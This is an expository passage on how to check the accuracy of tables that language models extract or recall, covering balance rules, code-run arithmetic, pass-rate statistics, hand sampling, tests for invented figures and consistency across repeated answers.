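The models did much worse on errors that nobody had planted. The researchers collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found real inconsistencies, mostly in the sums of long tables. The best models found between 7% and 11% of them. An estimate from 45 documents is rough, but the gap from the 68% found for planted errors is too wide to be chance. The real errors typically involved 19 separate passages or figures, compared with 5 for the planted ones. Experts inventing an inconsistency may also choose one that is easier to see than a mistake in the middle of a long column.

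A program can easily add up a long column if it knows which rows belong to the total, so coded rules should help most on the reports where models did worst.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

A language model can read labels and work out which figures a rule applies to, while a program can do the calculation without mistakes, and several systems divide the work this way. Pang and colleagues trained models to recognize when figures in different tables in company documents state the same fact, such as net assets at the end of 2024. A simple program can then test whether the two figures are equal. More than 20% of the facts in such documents appear more than once.

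Matching the figures is difficult because a document with thousands of them has millions of possible pairs. Pang and colleagues use a quick comparison to discard most pairs before a larger model examines the rest. At matching figures, their system scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision. This was roughly ten points higher than earlier methods. If the system misses a pair, the program never compares the two figures, and any inconsistency between them goes unnoticed.

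Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LAVA*, a system built at the Canadian bank BMO, apply the idea to mortgage applications. For an arithmetic rule, it works in four steps:

1. The language model receives the rule and the contents of the document, and writes a formula.
2. A program calculates the result.
3. Another call to a language model compares the formula with the rule.
4. If they don't match, the model writes a new formula, with the rejected one as an example of what to avoid.

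Shu and colleagues tested LAVA on about 1,000 scanned documents with several dozen rules from the bank's staff. They then removed or weakened one component at a time. These are the shares of answers that failed to match the experts' answers exactly, for two groups of arithmetic checks:

| Version | Unconstrained checks | Constrained checks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5% | 7% |
| Model does the arithmetic itself | 10% | 56% |
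| Code does the arithmetic, table supplied as plain text | 8% | 48% |
| Code does the arithmetic, table supplied as Markdown | 5% | 55% |
| Code does the arithmetic, page images only | 9% | 66% |

Without the calculating program, failures on constrained checks rose from 7% to 56%. They rose almost as much, or more, when the model kept the program but received a poorer version of the table. The full system gives the model a marked-up table that records each cell's row, column and section. Without that information, the model can put the wrong figures into a correct formula, so the result is wrong even though the program's arithmetic is correct. Plain text did slightly better than Markdown on these checks, which Shu and colleagues say is because it preserves column alignment better.

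The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and removing the calculating program would probably reduce a current model's performance less. The experiment also didn't test how well LAVA chooses rules. LAVA normally searches a library for the rules that apply to a document, but here every version received the right rules in advance.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested whether access to code helps a model that has to decide for itself what to check. They planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. About a quarter were numerical, ranging from a small difference between the abstract and the main text to percentages that add up to more than 100. Their own reviewing system, Skepthical, has a separate module that tests a paper's numerical statements by running Python code. Here is the share of numerical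 errors that it and some other reviewers found:

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with code, one-sentence prompt | 42% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 79% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with code, detailed instructions | 91% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 80% | 91% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 91% |

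Access to code alone did not improve results. When asked in one sentence to review an astrophysics paper, Claude read it and replied without writing any scripts. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts across the astrophysics papers, and recall was 12 points higher than with the same instructions and no code. On the machine learning papers, which contain fewer calculations to check, the difference was too small to be significant.

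Skepthical always runs its numerical checks, yet GPT-5.5 without code found just as many errors. Most of these errors are harder to notice than to calculate, since checking them only requires comparing two figures or adding up a few percentages. One advantage of code is that a reader can see exactly what the program tested and run it again.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every reviewer on untouched papers. In those papers, 2.8% of the problems that Skepthical reported in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly false. These are percentages of all reported problems, of every kind, so they can't be compared with the 95% or 100% in Panda's table, which is the percentage of clean statements that a model flagged.

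### Wrong rules, wrong cells and missing rules

Suppose that the firm's cost table from earlier has an extra row. Personnel costs are 420, of which overtime is 30. Capital is 85, transport 42, other costs 63 and the total 610. A model has to write a formula for checking the total, and a program calculates the discrepancy, both for a correct copy and for a copy that has 12 instead of 42 for transport:

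| Formula | Correct copy | Copy with 12 for 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the four parts | 0 | −30 |
| Add all five rows, including overtime | +30 | 0 |
| Add the parts but leave out other costs | −63 | −93 |
| No formula for the total | No check | No check |

The program's arithmetic is right in every row. If the model counts overtime twice, the correct copy fails and the wrong one passes, because the extra 30 cancels the missing 30. That coincidence would be rare in practice, but the false alarm would occur on every correct table of this kind. Both copies fail if the model leaves out a row, and both pass if there is no formula.

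LAVA's second model call can catch a formula that contradicts its rule, but not a rule that is wrong for the document. A reader who has many tables of the same kind can test the rule on all of them. If it fails on nearly all, as some of Panda's thirty rules did, the rule is more likely to be wrong than the tables are. If the failures all show the same kind of gap, such as parts that add up to less than the total, the rule's list of parts is probably incomplete.

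A person can more easily spot when a formula uses the wrong cells if the program prints the label and position of every figure beside the formula. They can then see, for example, that the sum includes overtime or that a figure came from last year's column, without redoing the calculation.

A missing rule produces no alarm, so the reader has to look for it. The program can help by listing every figure that no formula used. In Panda's experiment, errors in such figures went undetected even at 20%. A reader who has the source can check those figures against it.

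## What does a pass rate say about the accuracy of a model's table?

A pass rate is the share of checks in which the figures satisfy the rule. When Aggarwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract seven volumes of Karnataka's budget, 1,952 of their 2,311 checks passed, or 84%. That is not the share of figures or tables that were right. At an 84% pass rate, more than 99% of the figures can be right if the sums are long and the errors scattered, but hardly any could be right if the model invented them.

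### Two pass rates from one budget

The 84% combines two kinds of check:

| Check | Number | Passed | Pass rate | Range across volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending lines add up to the total above them | 1,634 | 1,304 | 80% | 74–85% |
| The same total, taken from two tables, agrees | 677 | 648 | 96% | 93–98% |

Equally accurate copying of totals and spending lines could explain both of Gemini's pass rates, because a sum has more entries that could be wrong than a comparison of two totals. Suppose that every entry is right with the same probability q, and that errors are independent and never cancel. Two totals then agree with probability q², and a sum with n entries, including the total, holds with probability qⁿ. The 96% pass rate for comparisons implies that q is about 0.98, and at that accuracy sums with about ten entries would pass about 80% of the time. Nine spending lines under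 one total would be ordinary in a budget.

An entry here is probably a row of four figures, one for each year column. In the page 3 failure described earlier, two of the four columns matched, but the whole check still counted as failed. If errors are also independent across columns, a q of 0.978 for the row means that about 99.5% of individual figures are right.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether different tables gave the same hierarchy of budget headings, ignoring the numbers. The hierarchies were identical most often in Volume 5, at 97% of comparisons, but that volume had one of the two lowest pass rates for figures, at 81%. They were identical least often in Volume 2, at 74%, though its pass rate for figures was the second highest, at 87%. Which volume Gemini copied best therefore depends on the rule used to check the tables.

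The paper goes too far in presenting these rates as a way to get accuracy metrics without correct figures to compare against. Without them, it could not measure how many passing sums contained errors, or how many sums failed because of a misprint in the budget. The checks are more useful for the other purpose the paper mentions, locating the rows that a person should look at.

### From sums to single figures

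To convert a pass rate into the accuracy of single figures, the reader needs to know how many figures each rule covers. If a sum covers ten figures, errors are independent and none cancel, the sum holds only when all ten are right:

q¹⁰ = 0.84, so q = 0.84^(1/10) ≈ 0.983

About 98.3% of the figures are then right. For sums of other lengths, the same pass rate gives:

| Figures in each sum | Share of figures right |
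|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% |
| 5 | 96.6% |
| 10 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 99.1% |
| 50 | 99.7% |

Zhou and Snyder tested the formula behind this table on election returns from Wisconsin. They had 2,201 columns, each listing one candidate's votes in the towns and wards of one county, and 2,042 of them added up exactly to a credible printed total. In the four volumes that cover general elections, none of the 72 columns with 15 rows or fewer failed the check. Of the 24 columns for Milwaukee County, which have hundreds of rows, 58% failed. If each cell is defective with probability θ, a column of R rows should fail with probability

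1 − (1 − θ)^R

The best fit was 1.1 defects per 1,000 cells. At this rate, 99% of ten-row columns pass but only 47% of 693-row columns do, although their cells are equally accurate. Zhou and Snyder also tested how steeply failures rise with length by raising R to a power estimated from the data. The power would be 1 if defects were independent, and the estimate was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.33.

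Some defects, however, come from the source rather than the model. The fifth volume, which covers the 1924 primary, had 5 defects per 1,000 cells, and 66 of its 79 failures were errors in the printed book. Treating that volume's pass rate as a measure of copying accuracy would count the printer's errors as the model's.

When errors cluster, a different calculation works better. If no errors cancel and every failure is due to a copying error, then

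share of figures wrong = failure rate × (wrong figures per failing sum ÷ figures per sum)

With ten figures per sum and a failure rate of 16%, the result depends on how many wrong figures a failing sum contains:

| Wrong figures in each failing sum | Share of all figures right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% |
| 5 | 92.0% |
| 10 | 84.0% |

If errors are independent, a failing sum contains 1.08 wrong figures on average, which gives the earlier estimate of 98.3% accuracy. If the model mixes up half the rows on a bad page, the average may be 5 and the accuracy 92%. Clustered errors don't always have this effect: if the model skips one row of a wide table, every column sum fails, but each column is missing only one figure, so 98.4% is still about right. A reader can estimate the average by checking the figures in twenty or thirty failing sums against the source.

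Errors that cancel also leave wrong figures in sums that pass, though rarely when the model is accurate. Zhou and Snyder show that if a share e of the figures is wrong, and two errors cancel with probability κ, the share of wrong figures in passing sums of n figures is approximately

(n − 1) × κ × e²

Zhou and Snyder estimate κ at 4.4% for errors that resemble the discrepancies in Wisconsin. With ten figures per sum and 1.7% of them wrong, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.01%, or one wrong figure in 8,000. Checking the total helps less in long columns because n − 1 grows. If κ could be as high as one half, they can guarantee only that checking the total of a 693-row column reduces the error rate to 81% of what it was.

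The formula leaves out errors that by their nature don't change the sum. One typist Zhou and Snyder hired put 69 figures in the wrong row of the right column. Six of those figures were in a column that still added up, so that column passed the check.

### How many passing tables are wrong?

A reader who wants to use a table that passed usually cares more about whether it contains an error than about the average figure. As with flagged tables, the chance of an error depends on recall, the false alarm rate and the share of tables that were wrong to begin with.

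Suppose that a model copies 1,000 tables and gets 200 of them wrong. The check has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tables | 120 | 80 |
| Correct tables | 40 | 760 |
| All | 160 | 840 |

Of the 840 tables that pass, 80 (9.5%) are wrong, compared with 120 (75%) of the 160 that fail. Since 20% of all the tables are wrong, a table that passes is about half as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. That may not be reliable enough for someone who needs every figure to be correct.

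The pass rate in this example is 84%, the same as in Karnataka, but many other combinations produce it too. Write w for the share of tables that are wrong, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate:

pass rate = w(1 − r) + (1 − w)(1 − f)

This is one equation with three unknowns. Here are four ways to get 84%:

| Recall | False alarm rate | Tables wrong | Passing tables wrong | Failing tables wrong |
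|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 13% | 1.5% | 73% |
| 60% | 5% | 20% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 5% | 73% | 70% | 92% |
| 60% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 8% |

In the bottom row, nearly all the tables are correct, and most of the failures come from rounding, misprints or badly chosen rules. Recall can be even lower than 20%, as it was for the coded rules in *FinVerBench* on planted errors that linked one year to another. Planted errors can supply values for r and f, and the equation then gives w, but only if the model's own errors resemble the planted ones.

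Zhou and Snyder's experiments include hand-checked values, so they show how much the meaning of a pass can vary in practice. They applied the check to the output of several readers:

| Figures checked | Columns that passed | Wrong columns among them |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of clean pages that typists had keyed | 47 | 1 |
| Open-source text recognition on clean pages, with its words rearranged into columns by a program | 26 | 1 |
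| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three badly scanned pages | 51 | 0 |
| Open-source text recognition on the same three pages | 23 | 23 |

On the clean pages, open-source programs got 73 of 100 columns wrong, but the check caught all but one of them, so its high recall made up for the poor copying. On the badly scanned pages, the same kind of program got no column right, so every column that passed was wrong, as it would have been at any recall below 100%. In 16 of the 23 columns that passed, the figure that matched the sum wasn't the column's printed total. On the same pages, Claude got 67 of 77 columns completely right. Eight of the ten it got wrong should have added up, and the check caught all eight.

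These samples are small, but the comparison is clear enough. A matching sum is strong evidence that a column is correct when the copying is already fairly good. When a reader program produces many columns and most are wrong, some of the wrong ones will add up by accident.

### Checking a sample by hand

The missing number is the share of passing tables that are wrong, and a person can estimate it by drawing some passing tables at random and comparing them with the source. If a share u of the passing tables is wrong, a sample of n tables contains no wrong ones with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on u, with 95% confidence:

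| Tables checked, none wrong | Upper limit on the share wrong |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dividing 3 by the number of tables gives almost the same limits. If one of the 300 tables is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Checking a sample of failing tables as well lets the reader estimate the total share of tables that are wrong and the recall of the checks. In the example of 1,000 tables, large enough samples would show that about 9.5% of the passing tables and 75% of the failing ones are wrong. The total share wrong is then 0.84 × 9.5% + 0.16 × 75% = 20%, and recall is (0.16 × 75%) ÷ 20% = 60%. If the reader instead found no errors in 300 passing tables, at most about 8 of the 840 would be wrong, compared with 120 of the failing ones, so recall would be at least 93%. This method measures recall on mistakes the model actually makes, unlike an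 experiment with planted errors.

The limit holds only if the sample is random. Errors cluster, so three hundred figures from ten neat pages are weak evidence about the rest of a volume, and it is better to draw whole tables from every part. The checker also has to notice the errors, and someone who looks at the model's figure first may misread a blurred page to match it. If checkers would miss a fifth of the wrong tables, the limit rises from 1% to 1.2%. The result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of document tested.

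Official records can sometimes replace the hand-checking. Zhou and Snyder found official county totals for 934 of the passing Wisconsin columns, and the sums matched in 933. The exception was one candidate's vote in Rock County in 1960, where the column added up to 20,690 but the official total is 20,890. For a random sample, one mismatch in 934 would put the upper limit on the mismatch rate at about 0.5%. However, the official totals covered only the two leading candidates, and they can confirm a column's sum but not each town's votes.

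Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen (2025), in *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data*, used Google's Gemini to extract tables of early American car registrations. They also transcribed 364 tables by hand, with 50,653 numerical cells, and used 79 of them to improve their instructions to the model. On the other 285, the model's figure matched the correct one exactly in 95.4% of cells. If errors at that rate were independent, a sum of ten figures would add up 62% of the time, and a column listing a hundred counties would add up less than 1% of the time.

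A comparison with correct figures also shows how large the errors are, which a pass rate doesn't. Of the cells the model filled in, 99.4% were within 10% of the correct figure. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues then ran eight statistical analyses of car ownership on both the model's data and the correct data. The main effects had the same sign and statistical significance in all eight, although in two the estimated size differed by more than chance would explain. The remaining errors mattered little for these analyses, even though many column totals would probably have failed an exact check.

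### Figures from memory

All of this assumes that there is a source page to compare the table with. When a model writes statistics from memory, the share of wrong figures is often much higher, and there may be no total that the figures should add up to.

At the International Monetary Fund, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, tested whether chatbots could supply official statistics. They asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes the results:

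| How they asked | Prompts | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication supplied | 5 | 14% |

Tebrake and colleagues call the wrong figures "dangerously 'reasonable'". No balance rule could have caught them, because the table has 56 growth rates and growth rates don't add up to a total. The rate for the whole group is an average weighted by the size of each economy, so checking it requires figures that the table doesn't contain. The only checks left are bounds, and a growth rate of 1.9% in place of 2.4% satisfies any sensible bound.

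Accuracy also varies greatly with the subject. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (*NaijaFacts*, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health, such as a country's fertility rate, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, got 66% to 79% of the British and American answers right in English, but no model got more than 31% of the Nigerian answers right in any language. Letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference, so the models mostly lacked the knowledge. Afolabi and colleagues then extended the test to all 54 African countries, and their best model was right on 98% of questions about politics and 26% of those about statistics. A model can therefore write fluently and correctly about a country while getting most of its statistics wrong, and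 checking a sample of British tables by hand does not show how accurate the Nigerian ones are.

Models are also less accurate on older data. In the Federal Reserve study by Crane and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5's typical error in quarterly economic growth was 1.1 percentage points for the 2010s and 3.7 for the 1950s. Its typical error in unemployment was 0.07 points for the 2010s and 0.36 for the 1950s. Errors also roughly doubled over the last year or so before the model's training data ended, perhaps because people had written less about those months. Newer models probably do better. Crane and colleagues note that Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured higher accuracy, and think the model or the prompt may explain the difference.

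When a model gives a wrong figure from memory, it is often a real figure that belongs somewhere else. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without access to search, for every state's income limits for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. For infants in New Mexico, GPT gave 405% of the poverty level, which is New York's limit. On 25 of the 153 questions, GPT gave another state's current limit in both of two separate attempts, and Claude did so on 10. Both models also gave out-of-date limits. Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma matches Iowa's current limit, but Feng counted it as out of date because it was Oklahoma's own limit in 2018. All of these answers would pass a check that limits fall within the range found among the states.

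### Why an invented table can satisfy every sum

A total that a model calculates from its own parts tests only its addition, and a model writing from memory can produce every total this way. Suppose that someone asks for the number of births in a country's three regions:

| | Model's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| North | 212 | 190 |
| South | 148 | 171 |
| East | 96 | 88 |
| Total | 456 | 449 |

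A table's totals can all add up even when every figure in it is wrong. For example, a model can invent all the inner cells of a table and add them up by row and by column, and the resulting totals will satisfy every rule. Some of the balance sheets in Tumpati and colleagues' bookkeeping test were also consistent but wrong.

In the earlier equation, recall is zero for a model that always adds correctly. If 80% of the tables it writes from memory are wrong, its pass rate is still 100%, and 80% of the passing tables are wrong. A failed check does show that at least one figure is wrong, if the table is supposed to add up.

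A near-perfect pass rate can even be a reason for suspicion. If a model remembered each of ten figures separately, with a 70% chance of getting each one right, the sum would hold in about 3% of tables. So when tables from memory nearly always add up, the model has either remembered whole tables or calculated some of the figures from the others, and the sum alone doesn't show which. Remembering whole tables is possible, since Afolabi and colleagues point out that 81 of their 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, and a model that had memorized that report could answer most of the questions.

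The kind of smoothing that Crane and colleagues found in Claude's growth figures can also leave a total correct. If a firm sold 30, 18, 26 and 26 units in the four quarters of a year and a model gives 25 for each, the total is still 100.

### Tests for invented figures

Some rules constrain a figure without using a total. One is the GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017 to find impossible averages in psychology papers. Suppose that 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and that a table gives their average as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A sum of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a sum of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of 25 answers has an average of 3.47.

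With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings after the decimal point can occur, so the test catches about three-quarters of averages that a model makes up without regard to the rule. With 50 people it catches half, and with 100 or more it catches none, because every ending is possible. The test also works for percentages, since 37% of 25 people would be 9.25 people, which is impossible. The reader has to know how many people answered each question, because 3.47 is a possible average if only 19 of the 25 did (66 ÷ 19). A model can also pass the test by inventing the individual answers and calculating their average, just as it can invent figures that add up to the stated total.

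In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for statistical signs of invention instead of impossible figures. They had GPT-4o write 976 research papers about language technology, including results of experiments nobody had run, and compared the tables with those in 1,012 real papers. The invented tables were too regular. They repeated values more often, their columns were more likely to rise or fall steadily, and their figures had fewer decimal places. Real tables more often contained figures equal to the difference or percentage change between neighbouring figures, as happens when researchers report an improvement over an earlier result.

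Three doctoral students judged 50 tables, half of them invented, and had trouble telling which were invented. They scored 0.66 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Huang and colleagues trained a program on these regularities, together with a measure of how well a small language model predicts a table's digits compared with its headings. The headings of invented tables looked ordinary, but the digits were less predictable than the headings would suggest. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, the program flagged 93% of the papers by GPT-4o. It flagged only 22% of 197 papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model whose papers were not used in training.

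If 10 papers in 1,000 were invented by GPT-5.2, the program flags about 2 of them and about 53 real papers, so about 96% of its alarms are false. Of the papers that pass, 0.8% are invented, compared with 1% before the check. The program scores a paper by its typical table, so one invented table among several real ones may not affect the result. Huang and colleagues recommend it only for choosing which papers a person should examine.

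## Does agreement between repeated answers add to what the rules show?

A model writing from memory can produce a table in which the totals add up even though every figure is wrong. A reader can often detect such a table by asking for it again in a new conversation, because a model that hasn't learned the figures will probably give different ones.

Asking again tests something different from a balance rule. Answers are stable if the model gives the same figures each time, and an answer is coherent if its own figures fit together. Suppose that a reader asks two models three times for two parts and their total:

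| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10, 20, total 35 | 10, 20, total 35 | 10, 20, total 35 |
| Model B | 10, 10, total 20 | 20, 40, total 60 | 30, 10, total 40 |

Model A gives the same figures each time, but they break the rules, so at least one figure is wrong. Model B's three tables follow the rules but all differ from one another, so at least two of them are wrong. A third model could pass both tests and still be wrong, for example by giving last year's figures every time.

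### How the sampling methods work

How much a model's answers vary depends on a setting called temperature. At zero, the model nearly always takes the likeliest next word.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variation to improve answers in three steps:

1. Show the model worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before answering.
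2. Draw many answers to the same question at a temperature above zero.
3. Ignore the reasoning and take the most common final answer.

One of the paper's questions describes a 60-mile bicycle trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM chose the most likely word at each step, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled answers reached the correct 25 by different routes. Taking the most common of 40 answers to each question raised PaLM's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. This works because a calculation can go wrong in many ways that seldom lead to the same number, which is still true although PaLM is long obsolete.

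Wang and colleagues also noticed that the more the answers agreed, the more often the most common one was right. Researchers have since used the share of answers that match the most common one as a measure of confidence.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) extends the comparison to prose. The model writes a passage, then several more from the same prompt, and a program scores each sentence of the first passage by how well the others support it. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists several ways to compare the passages, from counting shared word sequences to asking a language model. Asking a model worked best but needed a lot of computing. The test data were 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. A single score for a sentence can hide a wrong fact beside a right one. Scoring a whole table row would have the same problem, so it is better to score each figure separately.

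Semantic entropy, which Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, credit to Farquhar and colleagues, measures how widely the answers spread. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording don't count. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With logarithms to base 2, five readings of one figure might give:

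| Five answers | Share of the most common | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 42, 42, 42, 42, 42 | 100% | 0 |
| 42, 42, 42, 12, 12 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 42, 42, 42, 12, 47 | 60% | 1.37 |

The last two rows have the same simple share but different entropy. Kossen and colleagues put the extra computation the method needs at five to ten times that of a single answer.

Grouping is easier for figures than for prose, because a program can convert "1.2 million" and "1,200,000" to the same number and compare them exactly. But entropy ignores how far apart the answers are, so 42 and 43 count as no closer than 42 and 42,000. Good estimates from memory can therefore look as unstable as guesses. For estimates, the range of the answers is more informative.

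### Recent evidence on figures

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) compares these measures on questions about tables. One method, which needs no random sampling, supplies the same table in four text formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV) and counts how many of the four answers agree. Accuracy was above 85% when all four agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did.

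Voss used 836 harder questions, of which the models got at most 43% right, to calculate the chance that a correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

| Measure of confidence | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage that the model states with its answer | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Model's verdict when asked if its answer is correct | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
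| Agreement among five answers | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy of the same five answers | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Agreement across four formats | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Agreement was clearly the better guide here, and entropy added almost nothing to a simple count. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for two models answering factual questions. Their stated confidence was informative, but agreement was a poor substitute because separate answers often repeated the same error. How useful agreement is therefore depends on the model and the kind of question.

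How well agreement indicates correctness also seems to depend on how many wrong answers are possible. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. Some questions came from a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and others were science questions with four options. For the two smaller models, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.47 to 0.59 in mathematics but only 0.21 to 0.38 in science, probably because wrong answers coincide less often when there are a thousand possible answers. Figures in a table, like the mathematics answers, can take many values.

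The largest model, GPT-4.1, had lower correlations on both, 0.31 and 0.20. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the shared answer was wrong. Its answers agreed more often than GPT-4.1 mini's but were no more accurate.

### Coherence tests outside tables

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for mistakes in models whose answers people cannot check. They compare a model's answers to different questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup cannot exceed its chance of getting through the group stage. If a model's forecasts break that rule, at least one is wrong, but the rule doesn't identify which, just as a single total doesn't identify the wrong part.

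One experiment used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. The program scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Across 200,000 such positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. These differences show that at least one of the scores is wrong, even when the correct score is unknown.

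GPT-4 did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked it to forecast quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the 100-metre world record in successive years, and 16% of its sets of forecasts strongly violated that constraint. When they asked for the probability of each of two events, and of each event given the other, 59% of the sets strongly violated the laws of probability.

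They also reworded questions without changing the meaning, and 12.5% of those sets gave strongly different forecasts. To find out how much of this was chance, they asked the model the same question four times. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations, so someone who only repeated the same question would have missed most of the inconsistency.

### Does incoherence predict error?

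In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasters that break the laws of probability are also less accurate. They used ten rules and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Republicans and the Democrats each a 60% chance of winning the same election. A bettor who sells a bet on each party for 60 cents, with a $1 payout if that party wins, collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

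If the forecasts for an event and its opposite are p and q, the guaranteed profit in the type of market they assume is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.06 for 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss the required total by 0.1, so a plain discrepancy, like those in earlier sections, would be the same for both. This measure is larger for the second pair because a gap of that size matters more when one of the events is almost certain.

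Paleka and colleagues compared the violations with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. These are the correlations across forecasters, each a combination of a model and a way of prompting it:

| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
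| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The choice of rule mattered a great deal. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten rules combined. The correlations compare whole forecasters, so they help in choosing between two models but don't show which of a model's forecasts are wrong.

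Enforcing the rules did not reliably make forecasts more accurate when Paleka and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o mini. Their program asked related questions and then adjusted the forecasts to probabilities that were consistent with each other. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but not reliably so on other rules. Fluri and colleagues similarly found that improving consistency on one rule did not improve it on another. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 1 fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17%.

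Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies several of the rules. Similarly, a table of zeros satisfies every sum.

### Errors that every answer repeats

The main objection to relying on agreement is that the answers may share an error. Suppose that a table has 1,000 figures. The model always misreads 20 of them, and has a 5% chance of misreading each of the others whenever it copies the table. If random misreadings never coincide, the reader can expect:

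| Copies made | Figures on which all copies agree | Wrong figures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 69 (6.9%) |
| 3 | 860 | 20 (2.3%) |
| 5 | 778 | 20 (2.6%) |
| 10 | 607 | 20 (3.3%) |

The second and third copies remove nearly all the random errors. Further copies only reduce the number of correct figures on which every copy agrees, while the 20 systematic errors remain.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) reports an extreme case of answers that agree but are wrong. It tested four models on eye charts of 61 letter Es facing left, right, up or down. On four of the charts every E faced the same way, so a consistent reader would give the same direction 61 times, even if it was wrong. Gemini, in its fast mode, did this in 96% of trials but got only 43% of the letters right across all the charts. Claude did it in every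 trial but misread the whole upward-facing chart each time, mostly as facing down. A single direction accounted for more than half of each model's errors. These results show agreement within one answer, but a fixed bias towards one direction would also make repeated answers agree.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. They often did in the eye-chart experiment, where all four models gave the same direction for only 32% of the letters in fast mode. The majority label was mostly right, so models that agreed with it more often were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.998). Wasif and colleagues warn that the majority label would be misleading if the models shared a bias.

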